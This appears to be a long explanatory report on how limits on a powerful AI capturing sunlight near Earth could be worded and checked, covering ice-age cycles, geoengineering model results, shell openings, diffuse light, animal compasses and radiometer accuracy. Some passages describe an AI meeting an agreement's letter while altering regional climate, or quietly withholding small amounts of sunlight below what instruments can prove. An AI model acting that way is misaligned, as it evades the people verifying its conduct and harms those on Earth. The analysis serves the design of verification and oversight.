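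The first stage, from the start to the fastest melting, nearly always took 8,000–10,000 years. The next stage varied in length by several thousand years, and was longer when tilt peaked well after precession, which peaks here when Earth is closest to the Sun in northern summer. The gap between the two peaks accounted for 74–88 percent of the variation, depending on the record. The gap should not have had this effect if only one of the cycles mattered.

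To separate the roles of precession and tilt, the researchers shifted each thaw in time so that its fastest melting fell on a precession peak. The later return of ice then lined up with low tilt almost every time, with an agreement above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they lined up the fastest melting with a tilt peak instead, precession was only weakly linked to the return of ice, with an agreement below 0.4. The 0.95 figure somewhat overstates the agreement because it uses durations predicted from their fitted lines. With the measured durations, the agreement was 0.72 for the return of ice and 0.82 for the point with the least ice. Both are still higher than the values without the shift.

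They conclude that precession matters more for starting a thaw, while tilt matters more for completing it and bringing the ice back. The latitude of the ice could explain why. The largest ice sheets reached south of 55° N, where precession dominates changes in summer sunlight. New ice sheets start north of about 70° N, where tilt has more influence over the whole summer.

Barker and colleagues then looked for a rule to identify the major thaws. Precession has peaked 45 times in the past 950,000 years. In 25 cases, the rise towards the peak began while tilt was increasing or just before tilt began to increase. The first such peak after each minimum in eccentricity coincided with a major thaw, and these peaks account for every major thaw of the past 900,000 years.

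The fit is impressive, but the researchers derived the rule from the same thaws that it explains. They included the words "or just before" to accommodate one thaw that started about 2,000 years too early. The rule also misses two shorter warm periods that another method counts as full interglacials, and it fails before 900,000 years ago. A successful prediction would be a better test. The researchers calculate that ice would be returning at its fastest within the next 11,000 years if people had not added carbon dioxide to the air. That is very unlikely at present carbon dioxide levels, so this forecast can't be used to test the rule.

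### Ice, oceans and carbon dioxide

At the height of the last ice age, the world was about 5–7 °C colder than before industrialisation. A 0.25 percent change in total sunlight would alter absorbed energy by about 0.6 W/m², enough to change the global temperature by perhaps half a degree. Moving sunlight between seasons and latitudes does not change the global total, so it cannot directly cool the whole planet by several degrees either.

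Most of the cooling came from the climate's own responses. Growing ice sheets reflected more sunlight, and carbon dioxide fell from about 280 to 190 parts per million as the oceans stored more carbon. These changes reversed during a thaw. Barker and colleagues suggest that meltwater from northern ice weakened the Atlantic currents that carry heat north, which warmed the south and helped release carbon dioxide from the sea. This could explain why Antarctica warmed during the same thaws as the north, even though precession has opposite effects on summer sunlight in the two hemispheres.

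Tabor, Poulsen and Pollard (*Mending Milankovitch's theory*, 2014) measured some of these responses in a climate model. They varied tilt and precession separately across the range of the past 2.6 million years while keeping greenhouse gases constant. Precession can change early-summer sunlight at 60–75° N more than 2.5 times as much as tilt can. But tilt changed the yearly energy that the northern ocean absorbed by about 12 W/m², twice as much as precession did, because tilt alters the yearly sunlight there. Sea ice and forests also responded more strongly to tilt. As a result, each extra watt of summer sunlight warmed the northern summer 1.7 times as much when it came from tilt. The exact ratio is uncertain because the model's ocean has no currents and an earlier study found that precession had the larger effect on vegetation.

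The ice ages are therefore good evidence that redistributed sunlight can start a large change in climate while the yearly total stays almost the same. Because the effect depended on large northern ice sheets and changes in carbon dioxide, and took thousands of years, it is a poor guide to how much one redistributed watt changes the climate by itself. The same shift today would act on a warmer planet with much less ice.

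Tropical rain responds much faster, and the response doesn't require ice sheets. Between about 11,000 and 5,000 years ago, much of the Sahara had lakes and grassland. At the start of that period, precession made northern midsummer sunlight about 7 percent stronger than now, which warmed the land and drew monsoon rain further inland. Plants and moist soil amplified the change here too. Berger and Loutre mention other traces of the 23,000-year cycle in sediments that record African drought and the Asian monsoon.

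### Steady global temperature, different regional climates

In the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP), many research groups run the same experiment in their own climate models. In experiment G1, they quadruple carbon dioxide and simultaneously reduce sunlight by the same percentage everywhere. Each group adjusts the reduction in sunlight until the energy entering and leaving the planet balances to within 0.1 W/m² over the first ten years.

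*Climate model response from the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP)* (Kravitz, Caldeira and colleagues, 2013) compared 12 models, which needed cuts in sunlight of 3.5–5.0 percent. Over years 11–50, the mean global temperature stayed close to its pre-industrial value, but the tropics were 0.3 °C cooler and the polar regions 0.8 °C warmer. Polar warming ranged from none to 2.3 °C across the models.

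Cutting sunlight by the same percentage everywhere removes the most energy in the tropics, where sunlight is strongest, and none during the polar night. Carbon dioxide traps heat much more evenly. Together, the two changes left the tropics with 1.5 W/m² less than before and the poles with 2.4 W/m² more.

Rainfall was harder to restore than temperature. About 9 percent of the local temperature change from the extra carbon dioxide remained, compared with 45 percent of the local rainfall change. Global rainfall decreased by 4.5 percent. Dimming cools the surface more than the air above it, so moist air rises less and forms less rain, especially in the tropics. Plants also lose less water when carbon dioxide is high. Because evaporation decreased by the same percentage as rainfall, the ground would dry out less than the rainfall figure suggests.

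These residual changes are small compared with the effects of the extra carbon dioxide alone. The carbon dioxide warmed the Arctic by 10.5 °C, but dimming reduced that to 1 °C and prevented 97 percent of the loss of Arctic sea ice. *Comparing different generations of idealized solar geoengineering simulations* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 13 older and 7 newer models. Both groups needed an average cut in sunlight of 4.14 percent, and their temperature and rainfall results were statistically indistinguishable. This agreement is reassuring, though models that share parts of their code can also have the same errors.

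G1 would violate a limit on total watts because it reduces sunlight by a global average of about 14 W/m². It is relevant instead to clauses that fix the planet's energy balance or its mean temperature. An AI could comply with either kind of clause while the climate changed in most regions.

If a sunshade offset the waste heat from a swarm beyond Earth's orbit, the total energy reaching Earth would stay constant, but the tropics would probably cool and the poles warm, much as in G1. The shade would block the most sunlight in the tropics, while the waste heat would reach the poles as strongly as the equator. Nobody appears to have simulated this case in a full climate model.

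### Dimming that varies by latitude and season

Dimming sunlight unevenly might correct the pattern of climate changes that uniform dimming leaves. Douglas MacMartin and colleagues (2013) used a computer to choose how much to dim each latitude in each season. In their climate model, this reduced the remaining temperature and rainfall changes in the worst-affected region by 30 percent compared with uniform dimming. *Counteracting global warming by using a locally optimized solar radiation management* adjusts sunlight place by place to try to cancel all of the regional temperature change. It uses GREB, a simple energy model with fixed winds and clouds, so it cannot show how winds or clouds would respond.

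Space hardware may not be able to produce such detailed patterns. A sunshade would probably sit about 1.5 million km from Earth, where it can stay roughly in line with the Sun. The Sun is half a degree wide in the sky, so from that distance even a small shade casts a blurred shadow about 14,000 km across, wider than Earth. Moving the shade north or south of the line to the Sun can still dim one hemisphere more than the other. Joan-Pau Sánchez and Colin McInnes (2015) designed paths that move two shades this way with the seasons, and found smaller regional temperature errors than with fixed shades. Structures closer to Earth could make much sharper patterns. For example, planned orbiting mirrors would light 5 km spots.

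Most recent work concerns reflective particles in the stratosphere, which winds spread over wide bands of latitude. According to Brody, Zhang and colleagues (2025), existing plans that inject particles at several latitudes can control up to three measures of climate at once, but do not fully cancel the pattern of change from greenhouse gases. In *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026) searched for the best plan in two leading climate models and got substantially different answers. An inspector judging whether a particular pattern of sunlight was harmless would face the same disagreement.

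*Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) tests how much the seasons matter when artificial heating or cooling is used to restore the climate. A computer adjusted the heating or cooling in separate latitude bands, updating it every 14 days in one set of runs. The result was a clear seasonal cycle at 45° N and 45° S, with the two bands in opposite phase. But a constant pattern with the same averages restored the climate equally well. This does not show that seasonal changes are harmless, because, according to the paper, the score used was barely sensitive to the difference between the two patterns. The runs also covered only about three years, too short for the deep ocean or ice sheets to respond.

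### Moving 1 percent of the sunlight across the equator

Suppose shades and mirrors reduce the sunlight on the Northern Hemisphere by 1 percent and add the same power to the Southern Hemisphere. Each hemisphere receives an average of 340 W/m² over the year, so the north loses 3.4 W/m² and the south gains 3.4 W/m². The global total over the year stays the same. It also stays the same at every moment if the mirrors always add power at the same rate as the shades remove it.

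Precession and tilt make the seasons differ, but no orbital cycle can make one hemisphere receive more sunlight than the other over a full year. The ice-age record therefore contains no example of a lasting difference of even 1 percent, and evidence about its effects has to come from climate models and from events such as volcanic eruptions.

The tropical rain belt is the band near the equator where the trade winds of the two hemispheres meet and moist air rises. When one hemisphere gains energy, the air circulation changes in three linked ways:

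1. Air rises further into the warmer hemisphere, and the rain belt moves with it.
2. High above the ground, air carries energy back across the equator towards the cooler hemisphere.
3. Near the surface, the returning winds carry moisture into the warmer hemisphere, which feeds the rain there.

Climate models consistently predict that the rain belt moves towards the hemisphere that gains energy, here the south. A rough calculation gives the distance. If Earth reflects 30 percent of the light, the north absorbs 2.4 W/m² less, or about 0.6 petawatts over half the globe. To make up the loss, the air and oceans would have to carry that much extra heat north across the equator. Aaron Donohoe and colleagues (2013) found that the rain belt moves about 3 degrees of latitude for each petawatt the atmosphere carries. If the atmosphere carried all the extra heat, the belt would move almost 2 degrees,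 or about 200 km.

The real shift would probably be smaller, because the cooler north would send less heat to space and the oceans would carry some of the missing heat. Brian Green and John Marshall (2017) found that changes in the trade winds also drive ocean currents that move heat across the equator, which strongly reduces the shift. If the atmosphere carried only a quarter of the missing heat, the belt would move about 50 km. Clouds make the shift more uncertain. Russotto and Ackerman (2018), in *Changes in clouds and thermodynamics under solar geoengineering*, report that in G1, where the dimming was uniform, the belt moved north in one model and south in another.

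Evidence from volcanic eruptions supports the predicted direction. Jim Haywood and colleagues (2013) found that three of the four driest summers between 1900 and 2010 in the Sahel, the dry grassland south of the Sahara, followed large eruptions in the Northern Hemisphere, whose particles dim mostly that hemisphere. Four summers are a small sample, but in the group's climate model, northern particles also caused drought in the Sahel, while southern particles brought more rain.

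Yearly rainfall in the Sahel drops by roughly 1 mm for every kilometre further north. If this pattern moved south by 50–200 km, a village that now gets 500 mm a year would get 300–450 mm. Many farmers in the region already grow millet with little more rain than it needs, and near 300 mm the crop would often fail.

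## From which part of the sky the radiation comes

The Sun's disc fills about one part in 90,000 of the sky above the horizon. An agreement could specify how many watts reach every place at every hour without specifying where in the sky the light comes from. Direction affects how plants grow and how animals find their way. It also determines how large an opening Earth would need in a shell around the Sun.

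### The size of the opening

The figure usually quoted for the opening is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the shell. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, took it from OpenAI's model o1 and compared the lost sunlight to $77 out of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. The figure is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere centred on the Sun at Earth's distance. It equals the share of sunlight that Earth receives, but it equals the size of the opening only if all sunlight comes from a single point.

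The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light from each part of its disc crosses the shell at a different place on its way to Earth. The sizes below are calculated from geometry, not taken from a published design, for a shell at Mercury's average distance from the Sun, $r$ = 57.9 million km, with Earth at $d$ = 149.6 million km, a solar radius $R_S$ of 695,700 km and an Earth radius $R_E$ of 6,371 km.

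A hole sized for a point-like Sun would have a radius of $R_E\,r/d$, or about 2,470 km. Through it, someone on Earth, 91.7 million km away, would see a patch of the Sun about 4,020 km in radius, or 0.003 percent of the disc. Earth would receive about 0.05 W/m², and noon would be roughly as bright as 13 full Moons. The hole would let out 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W, exactly Earth's normal budget, but at Earth's distance this light would cover a circle 1.1 million km in radius, so nearly all of it would miss Earth. A clause based on the watts leaving the shell would therefore permit an almost dark Earth.

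To show the whole disc to everyone on the day side, the hole must reach the straight line from the edge of the Sun to the same edge of Earth. At the shell, that line is at a distance of

$$h=R_S\left(1-\frac{r}{d}\right)+R_E\,\frac{r}{d}\approx 429{,}000\ \text{km}$$

from the centre of the hole. The hole takes up $h^2/4r^2$ of the shell, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, about 30,000 times the usual figure. In Yudkowsky's comparison, the $77 becomes $2.3 million.

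Earth also moves, so the opening must either follow it or run all the way around the shell. In *Welfare Biology and AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Drescher (2026) estimates that a permanent gap along the plane of Earth's orbit would take up 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the shell. That gap is as wide as Earth appears from the Sun, so only a thin strip of the solar disc would be visible from Earth. A gap that showed the whole disc would take up $h/r$, or about 0.7 percent, of the shell.

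| Opening | Half-width at the shell | Share of the shell | Share of the Sun's disc visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving hole, point-like Sun | 2,470 km | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003% |
| Moving hole, whole disc | 429,000 km | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| Permanent gap, point-like Sun | 2,470 km | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |
| Permanent gap, whole disc | 429,000 km | 0.7% | 100% |

Freely orbiting collectors could not leave a permanent gap, because each moves in a plane through the Sun's centre and so must cross the plane of Earth's orbit twice on every lap or stay in it all the time. The pressure of sunlight can hold foil in place without an orbit, but only if the foil weighs no more than about 1.5 grams per square metre. Drescher starts from a design that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg published in 2013, whose mirrors weigh about 2,500 times as much per square metre.

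A moving hole looks more practical. Drescher suggests fitting collectors with thrusters so they can briefly move out of the way. Moving hundreds of thousands of kilometres would take a lot of fuel, but a flat collector could turn edge-on to the Sun while it crossed the opening. The crossing would take at most about six and a half hours. Either method needs upkeep because, as Drescher points out, collectors that failed or drifted would gradually block Earth's light.

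The AI need not lose much more energy through the larger hole. The hole would let out about 5.2 × 10²¹ W, of which Earth would intercept only one part in 30,000. Collectors farther out could catch most of the rest, so the AI's loss could stay close to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, plus the energy needed to build and run the collectors. The collectors' waste heat would also count towards Earth's budget.

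### Direct and diffuse light

Direct sunlight comes from the Sun's disc and casts sharp shadows. Diffuse light is sunlight that air, cloud or haze has scattered, so it comes from the whole sky. Plants generally use diffuse light more efficiently. Li and Yang (2015), in *Advantages of diffuse light for horticultural production and perspectives for further research*, give two main reasons: diffuse light reaches deeper into a stand of plants, and a leaf gains less from each extra photon.

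The leaf curve $I/(I+K)$ shows how these work together. Let $K$ be 500 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, and suppose direct light gives a top leaf 1,500 and the leaf below it 100. Together the two leaves photosynthesise at 0.92 times the maximum rate of one leaf. If each received 800, the total light would be the same but their combined rate would be 1.23 times that maximum, a third higher than before. Real crops gain less because their leaves are lit more evenly than in this example. Tao Li and colleagues (2014) grew tomatoes under clear glass and under glass that scattered the light but transmitted about as much. They calculated that scattering raised the crop's photosynthesis by about 7 percent.

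The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 left a haze of sulphate droplets in the stratosphere, which changed the mix of direct and scattered sunlight over the whole planet. Total sunlight at the ground fell by less than 5 percent, but the direct beam weakened by as much as 30 percent, according to SpaceNews.

Researchers had just set up a tower at Harvard Forest in Massachusetts to measure how much carbon dioxide the trees absorbed. In *Response of a Deciduous Forest to the Mount Pinatubo Eruption*, Gu, Baldocchi and colleagues (2003) combined the tower's readings from cloudless days with sunlight records from Albany, 120 km to the west, where diffuse light in 1992 was almost twice as strong as normal. They fitted a curve that accounted for the forest's different responses to direct and diffuse light, then used it to estimate photosynthesis in the same forest under the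 clearer skies of 1997. They calculated that the haze raised noon photosynthesis by 23 percent in 1992, 8 percent in 1993 and 4 percent in 1994.

As a check, they compared the forest's net carbon uptake on cloudless days with its average for 1995–2001. Uptake was about 18 percent higher in 1992, close to the 21 percent that the first method gave for the whole day. For 1993 the check gave 15 percent and the first method 6, so the 1992 result is more reliable. Cool soil in 1993 may explain part of the difference, because it gives off less carbon dioxide.

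Other studies found an effect without an eruption. *Model-based analysis of the impact of diffuse radiation on CO2 exchange* (Ollinger, Lee and colleagues, 2018) combined ten years of measurements in a temperate forest with a model of its carbon cycle. The diffuse share of sunlight explained significantly more of the year-to-year variation in the modelled carbon exchange than total sunlight did. *Impact of changes in diffuse radiation on the global land carbon sink* (Mercado, Bellouin and colleagues, 2009) simulated vegetation worldwide as haze and cloud changed in the late twentieth century. In the simulation, the rise in diffuse light increased the land carbon sink, the net amount of carbon that plants and soils take up, by about 25 percent. The sink is the small difference between the large flows of carbon into and out of the land, so the increase probably amounts to less than 1 percent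 of the world's photosynthesis on land.

Crops did worse than the forest. In *Estimating global agricultural effects of geoengineering using volcanic eruptions*, Proctor, Hsiang and colleagues (2018) compared the haze from Pinatubo and from El Chichón, which erupted in Mexico in 1982, with the maize, soy, rice and wheat yields that countries report to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (Physics World, *Geoengineering may not preserve crop yield*). They estimated that the change in sunlight after Pinatubo cut maize yields by about 9 percent and the other three by about 5 percent. For a similar artificial haze meant to cool the planet, they projected that the damage from scattered sunlight would roughly equal the benefit from cooling, according to the abstract quoted by TABLE, a food-research platform.

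The forest and crop results differ partly because a mature forest has many layers of shaded leaves that can gain from diffuse light, while a crop field has few such layers for much of the season. The forest study also covered only cloudless days. On cloudy days most light is already diffuse, so haze mainly makes it weaker. Maize leaves can use almost full sunlight, which may be why maize lost the most.

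Harvests also depend on more than photosynthesis. *Effects of diffuse light on the gross ecosystem primary productivity*, a 2024 study of winter wheat in northern China, cites measurements in which a maize field absorbed more carbon on cloudy days than on clear ones. Wood growth doesn't follow photosynthesis closely either. Krakauer and Randerson found in *Do volcanic eruptions enhance or diminish net primary production?* (2003) that northern trees grew narrower rings after large eruptions, probably because of the cold.

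These eruptions changed the total radiation, its direction and the temperature at once, so they can't show the effect of direction alone. The tomato experiment comes closer to isolating it, and suggests that dense vegetation would grow slightly more if a larger share of the same total radiation arrived as diffuse light. A sunshade in space would not have that benefit, because it weakens the direct beam without adding haze. Kravitz and colleagues note that dimming the Sun in a climate model leaves out the extra diffuse light that real particles would produce. Plant growth was one of the few results that differed much between their older and newer models.

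### Light from other parts of the sky

Mirrors in space could replace some of the Sun's direct light with light from elsewhere in the sky. They cannot make a patch of sky brighter than the Sun's surface, so to replace all of the direct light they would have to cover at least as much of the sky as the Sun does, either with one large mirror or with thousands of small ones.

The direction of sunlight affects how much of it each slope receives. At 45° N, the noon Sun at an equinox is halfway up the southern sky, and a hillside that slopes 30° to the south receives 3.7 times as much direct light as one that slopes 30° to the north. If mirrors supplied the same watts per square metre of level ground from directly overhead, the southern slope would lose 37 percent of its light and the northern slope would receive 2.4 times as much as before. Meters on level ground would show no change, but snow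 would melt earlier on shaded slopes and vines would ripen later on sunny ones.

A second sun could also lengthen the day. Suppose a shade halved the Sun's light at an equinox and distant mirrors returned the missing half from a point 90° further east along the Sun's path. The second sun would rise and set six hours after the first. Daylight would last about 18 hours instead of 12, although every place would still receive its usual energy over the day. For the six hours when both suns were up, everything in the open would cast two shadows. Plants that flower when nights are long would probably not flower.

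The pattern of polarisation in the sky would change too. Light is polarised when its waves vibrate mostly in one direction. Sunlight arrives unpolarised, but air polarises the light it scatters. For light that scatters once, the polarised share at an angle $\gamma$ from the Sun is

$$p=\frac{\sin^2\gamma}{1+\cos^2\gamma}$$

The polarisation of skylight is zero towards the Sun and greatest 90° away from it. In real skies it reaches about 70–80 percent at most, because some light scatters more than once. With two equal suns 90° apart, the point 90° from both would receive two equal sets of waves vibrating at right angles to each other. Their polarisations would cancel out at this point, where either sun alone would produce the strongest polarisation. Mirrors spread evenly over the sky would erase the pattern.

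Many animals use the Sun or this pattern as a compass, and some of the earliest evidence came from experiments with mirrors. In Tunisia in 1911, the physician Felix Santschi hid the Sun from walking ants and used a mirror so that it appeared on the opposite side. Many turned round and walked the other way. In the early 1950s, Gustav Kramer used mirrors to shift the apparent position of the Sun for caged starlings, and the direction they tried to migrate shifted with it.

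Honeybees can find their direction from a patch of blue sky by using the pattern of polarised light in it. Karl von Frisch reported in 1949 that when he turned a polarising filter above dancing bees, they changed the direction in which their dances pointed other bees to food. Desert ants use the same pattern to walk straight home after a winding search. One African dung beetle keeps a straight course at night using the polarisation pattern around the Moon, which is about a million times dimmer than the daytime pattern. When Marie Dacke and colleagues (2003) placed a filter over the beetles that turned the polarisation by 90°, the beetles turned by about the same angle.

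The evidence for birds is less consistent. Rachel Muheim and colleagues (2006) found that savannah sparrows use polarised light near the horizon at sunrise and sunset to set their magnetic compass, but experiments with other species have not always given the same result.

Animals with several compasses may still follow a false sun. William Keeton (1969) kept homing pigeons under artificial lighting that shifted their body clocks by six hours, so that they misjudged direction from the Sun. When he released them on sunny days, they set off about 90° off course. Under thick cloud, pigeons with the same clock shift headed for home, presumably using the magnetic field. A displaced sun could therefore mislead them more than having no visible sun. Young bees and pigeons learn the Sun's daily path from experience, so later generations might adapt to a second sun, but only if it kept a regular course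 and did not move whenever someone aimed the mirrors elsewhere.

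## Measuring the total and its spectrum

Satellites have measured total solar irradiance since 1978. For the first 25 years, most of their readings were about a third of a percent too high, and the scientists who ran the satellites did not know it. Anyone who had to prove that Earth was receiving too much or too little radiation would depend on the same kind of instrument.

### How a radiometer measures sunlight

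All the satellite instruments for the total use the same basic method. Sunlight passes through a precision aperture, a hole whose area the makers have measured very accurately, into a cavity with black walls that absorb nearly all of it. An electric heater keeps the cavity at a constant temperature. A measurement has three steps:

1. With a shutter over the aperture, the heater does all the work of keeping the cavity warm. The electronics record its power, $P_{\text{closed}}$.
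2. The shutter opens. Sunlight now does part of the heating, so the heater needs less power, $P_{\text{open}}$.
3. The difference between the two is the power of the absorbed sunlight.

Dividing by the area $A$ of the aperture and by the share $\alpha$ of the light that the cavity absorbs gives the irradiance:

$$E=\frac{P_{\text{closed}}-P_{\text{open}}}{\alpha A}$$

The operators then scale the result to Earth's mean distance from the Sun. Because the walls are black at nearly all the wavelengths that matter, a watt of ultraviolet counts the same as a watt of infrared, as it does in a total budget.

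The Total Irradiance Monitor (TIM), which flew on NASA's SORCE satellite from 2003 to 2020, had an aperture about 8 mm wide that let in roughly 0.07 W of sunlight. An error of 0.4 micrometres in that width would change the result by 100 parts per million (ppm), or 0.01 percent.

In orbit, sunlight slowly alters the black surface, and the electronics age. Most of these instruments therefore carry spare cavities that they rarely expose to the Sun. Comparing a spare with the cavity in daily use shows how much the daily one has changed.

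### From 1,365 to 1,361 W/m²

In the 1990s scientists settled on a total solar irradiance of 1,365.4 ± 1.3 W/m². The Total Irradiance Monitor (TIM) gave a value 4.6 W/m² lower. Greg Kopp, a University of Colorado physicist who has worked on TIM from the start, recalls in *Greg Kopp's TSI Page* that other researchers at first blamed this on a fault in the new instrument. In *A new, lower value of total solar irradiance*, Kopp and Lean (2011) argued that TIM was right. They gave 1,360.8 ± 0.5 W/m² for the quiet Sun of 2008, and attributed most of the difference to the order in which light passes through an instrument's two apertures.

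Besides the precision aperture, a radiometer has a larger aperture that limits its field of view. Older instruments had the larger aperture at the front and the precision aperture deep inside. The front aperture let in two to three times as much light as intended, and some of it bounced off edges and walls into the cavity and raised the reading. TIM has the precision aperture at the front, so very little stray light gets in.

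In 2008 the Colorado laboratory finished a test facility to settle the matter. It holds a radiometer and a reference detector in the same vacuum chamber and moves each in turn into the same beam of light. The reference detector works on the same principle as the radiometers but at very low temperature, which makes it more accurate. A duplicate of SORCE's TIM read 0.037 percent too low, with an uncertainty of 0.032 percent. A duplicate of VIRGO, a European radiometer that has been in space since 1995, read 0.743 percent too high.

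To isolate the stray light, the researchers widened the beam until it spilled over the edge of the front hole. This raised the reading of the VIRGO duplicate by 0.15 percent, and the readings of two units of PREMOS, another European instrument, by 0.10 and 0.04 percent. NIST, the US standards institute, found that light bending around the edge of the front hole added 0.13 percent to the readings of the American ACRIM radiometers, an excess that nobody had subtracted.

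None of these effects alone is as large as the 0.34 percent gap. Most of the VIRGO duplicate's error came from a poorly understood fault in how it measured the power of the light. The tests also used light of a single colour, so they could not give an exact correction for sunlight. Kopp and Lean therefore wrote that scattering and bending of light "likely" caused most of the offsets. The case has since become stronger. Kopp reports that correcting the older records for scattered light brings them down to TIM's level, and that three later instruments support the lower value. But all three were tested at the Colorado facility before launch, so their agreement depends partly on one laboratory's reference.

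The old error was three and a half times the stated uncertainty, and almost three times the 1.6 W/m² rise in the total from the quiet to the active part of the Sun's eleven-year cycle. The instruments' readings had largely matched because most of the instruments had the same layout. If an agreement signed in 1995 had fixed the total at 1,365.4 W/m², an inspector using TIM in 2003 would have found 590 terawatts missing (a terawatt is 10¹² W), about 30 times humanity's energy use, even though the true total had not changed. If the AI had instead supplied exactly 1,365.4 W/m², Earth would have absorbed about 0.8 W/m² more than before, enough to warm it by roughly half a degree.

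Radiometers still give different values for the total. The Chinese weather satellite Fengyun-3E carries two, the Swiss DARA and the Chinese SIAR. In *Assessment of Instrument Performance of the FY3E/JTSIM/DARA Radiometer*, Montillet, Finsterle and colleagues (2025) report that DARA reads 2.54 W/m² lower than SIAR and 2.90 W/m² lower than the newest American instrument. They also found a false step of 0.15 W/m² that recurred with the satellite's yearly manoeuvres, and traced it to an error in the correction for the aperture's own heat. Measurements of changes in the total differ much less. Adding DARA's corrected readings to the long-term record altered it by less than 0.015 W/m². Parties to an agreement who each used their own radiometer could therefore probably agree on whether the total had risen or fallen long before they agreed on its value.

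### The smallest breach that could be shown

NASA's TSIS-1, a pair of solar instruments on the International Space Station, includes an improved TIM. *Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning VI* (McWilliam, de Beurs and colleagues, 2026), which uses its data to study how a star's activity can hide its planets, gives the instrument's absolute accuracy as 100 ppm (0.14 W/m² for the total) and its stability as 10 ppm per year (0.014 W/m² per year). The TIM on SORCE was equally stable but accurate only to 350 ppm.

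An inspector would also have to account for changes in the Sun's output. Dark sunspots reduce it, while bright patches called faculae increase it. In October 2003, two large groups of sunspots caused the biggest short-term drop on record. Such drops can reach 4.6 W/m² and last for days or weeks, so solar changes alone would sometimes break a daily limit with a tolerance of 1 W/m².

Researchers can subtract most of this variation using observations of the Sun's surface. Kopp and Lean's model of sunspots and faculae accounts for 92 percent of the variation in TIM's readings and typically differs from the daily value by 0.09 W/m². *Revisiting the SATIRE-S irradiance reconstruction* (Chatzistergos, Krivova and colleagues, 2025) calculates the total from maps of the Sun's magnetic field, and the result has a correlation of 0.98 with TSIS-1's measurements. If the measured total fell and the maps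 showed no reason for it, something between the Sun and Earth might be blocking light. However, the researchers tune one setting of their model to match the radiometers, so the maps can check changes in the total but cannot confirm its absolute level.

The table combines these uncertainties in a rough calculation. A breach counts as clear when it reaches twice the combined uncertainty, which corresponds to about 95 percent confidence. The calculation assumes that the model's errors are independent from one 27-day rotation of the Sun to the next and come to 0.05 W/m² over a decade, and that the instrument always drifts in the same direction.

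| Test | Smallest clear breach (W/m²) | Whole Earth (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average against an agreed figure | 0.28 | 35 |
| Change over one year, same instrument | 0.08 | 10 |
| Change over ten years, same instrument | 0.29 | 37 |
| Change from quiet to active Sun, with no correction for solar activity | 1.6 | 200 |

Ten years of measurements give a less sensitive test than one year, because instrument drift builds up. An AI that withheld an extra 0.02 W/m² each year would be taking 25 terawatts after a decade, more than humanity uses, and TSIS-1 measurements could not clearly prove the loss. If the loss were spread evenly across the spectrum, it would cool Earth by only a few hundredths of a degree.

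Planets passing in front of the Sun test these limits in practice. When Venus crossed the solar disc in 2004 and 2012, TIM's readings fell by about 0.1 percent, as predicted. Mercury blocks only 0.003–0.005 percent, and Kopp counts none of the four Mercury crossings as a detection, because churning gas on the Sun makes its output fluctuate by about 0.01 percent over short periods. Even an object that permanently blocked as much light as Mercury would remove only 0.04–0.06 W/m², slightly less than the breach that could be shown after a year. These limits apply to steady light from the direction of the Sun.

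Comparing totals several decades apart is harder because the record comes from a series of instruments. Researchers have joined the same readings in different ways and obtained different trends. One version, built around the ACRIM instruments, shows the total rising by 0.48 ± 0.21 W/m² between the quiet periods of 1986 and 1996, while two others show practically no change. The ACRIM version relies on an older satellite, Nimbus-7, to bridge the 1989–1991 gap between two missions, and researchers are still publishing papers on the difference in trends more than 30 years later. Chatzistergos and colleagues compared Nimbus-7's readings with two independent sets of solar images and found a sudden rise in 1990 that neither set supports, which they attribute to the instrument.

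### Splitting the light by wavelength

The second instrument of TSIS-1, the Spectral Irradiance Monitor (SIM), measures spectral irradiance from 200 to 2,400 nm. A prism separates sunlight by wavelength and turns in small steps, so one narrow band after another falls on the detectors. Light-sensitive diodes measure wavelengths up to 1,650 nm. A small radiometer measures the longer wavelengths by comparing the heating from the light with electrical heating, much as TIM does. The radiometer also recalibrates the diodes.

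*Advancements in solar spectral irradiance measurements by the TSIS-1 spectral irradiance monitor* (Richard et al., 2024) describes the instrument's first five years. Before launch, its makers calibrated it with tunable lasers against a NIST standard and estimated its uncertainty at below 0.5 percent at every wavelength. An independently calibrated instrument on a small satellite agreed with it to within 1 percent over most of the wavelength range.

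SIM is far less accurate than TIM in percentage terms, but it would easily detect the ultraviolet swaps that leave the total unchanged. Moving 6.8 W/m² from the near infrared into UV-B would raise UV-B by 36 percent. Removing the 2 W/m² that makes ozone would leave SIM's shortest wavelengths almost dark. SIM scans the whole spectrum twice a day, so either change would appear in the next scan. Shifts between visible light and infrared are harder to detect, because 0.5 percent of the Sun's visible light is 2.6 W/m². An inspector with only the absolute values might miss a shift of that size.

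Keeping SIM stable is difficult, because sunlight darkens the prism. The ultraviolet does most of the harm, and the ultraviolet readings suffer most. SIM has three separate channels with different exposure to the Sun:

- Channel A works every day. Over five years, its readings at 220 nm fell by 10 percent.
- Channel B gets about 12 percent as much sunlight as A. It lost about 3 percent at 220 nm.
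- Channel C opens for about six hours twice a year.

The operators assume that the measured signal is the true irradiance multiplied by a factor that decays with exposure. In the simplest case this factor is $e^{-\kappa t}$, where $t$ is the total time in sunlight and $\kappa$ depends on the wavelength. When two channels observe the Sun at the same moment, the true irradiance cancels out of their ratio, so any change in the ratio must come from the instrument. The operators use channel C to correct channel B, then channel B to correct channel A.

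SIM's range contains 96.2 percent of the Sun's power. The other 52 W/m² lies mostly beyond 2,400 nm, and TIM's total includes it. Over five years, the sum of SIM's bands plus a constant 52 W/m² matched TIM's total to within about 50 ppm, or 0.07 W/m². If someone replaced several watts of visible sunlight with heat radiation from the Sun's direction, SIM's sum would fall while TIM's reading stayed the same.

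The comparison would not reveal errors that cancel each other within SIM's range, because the sum would stay the same. Richard and colleagues also warn that errors in the ultraviolet might go unnoticed in the sum, because the ultraviolet contains so little of the power.

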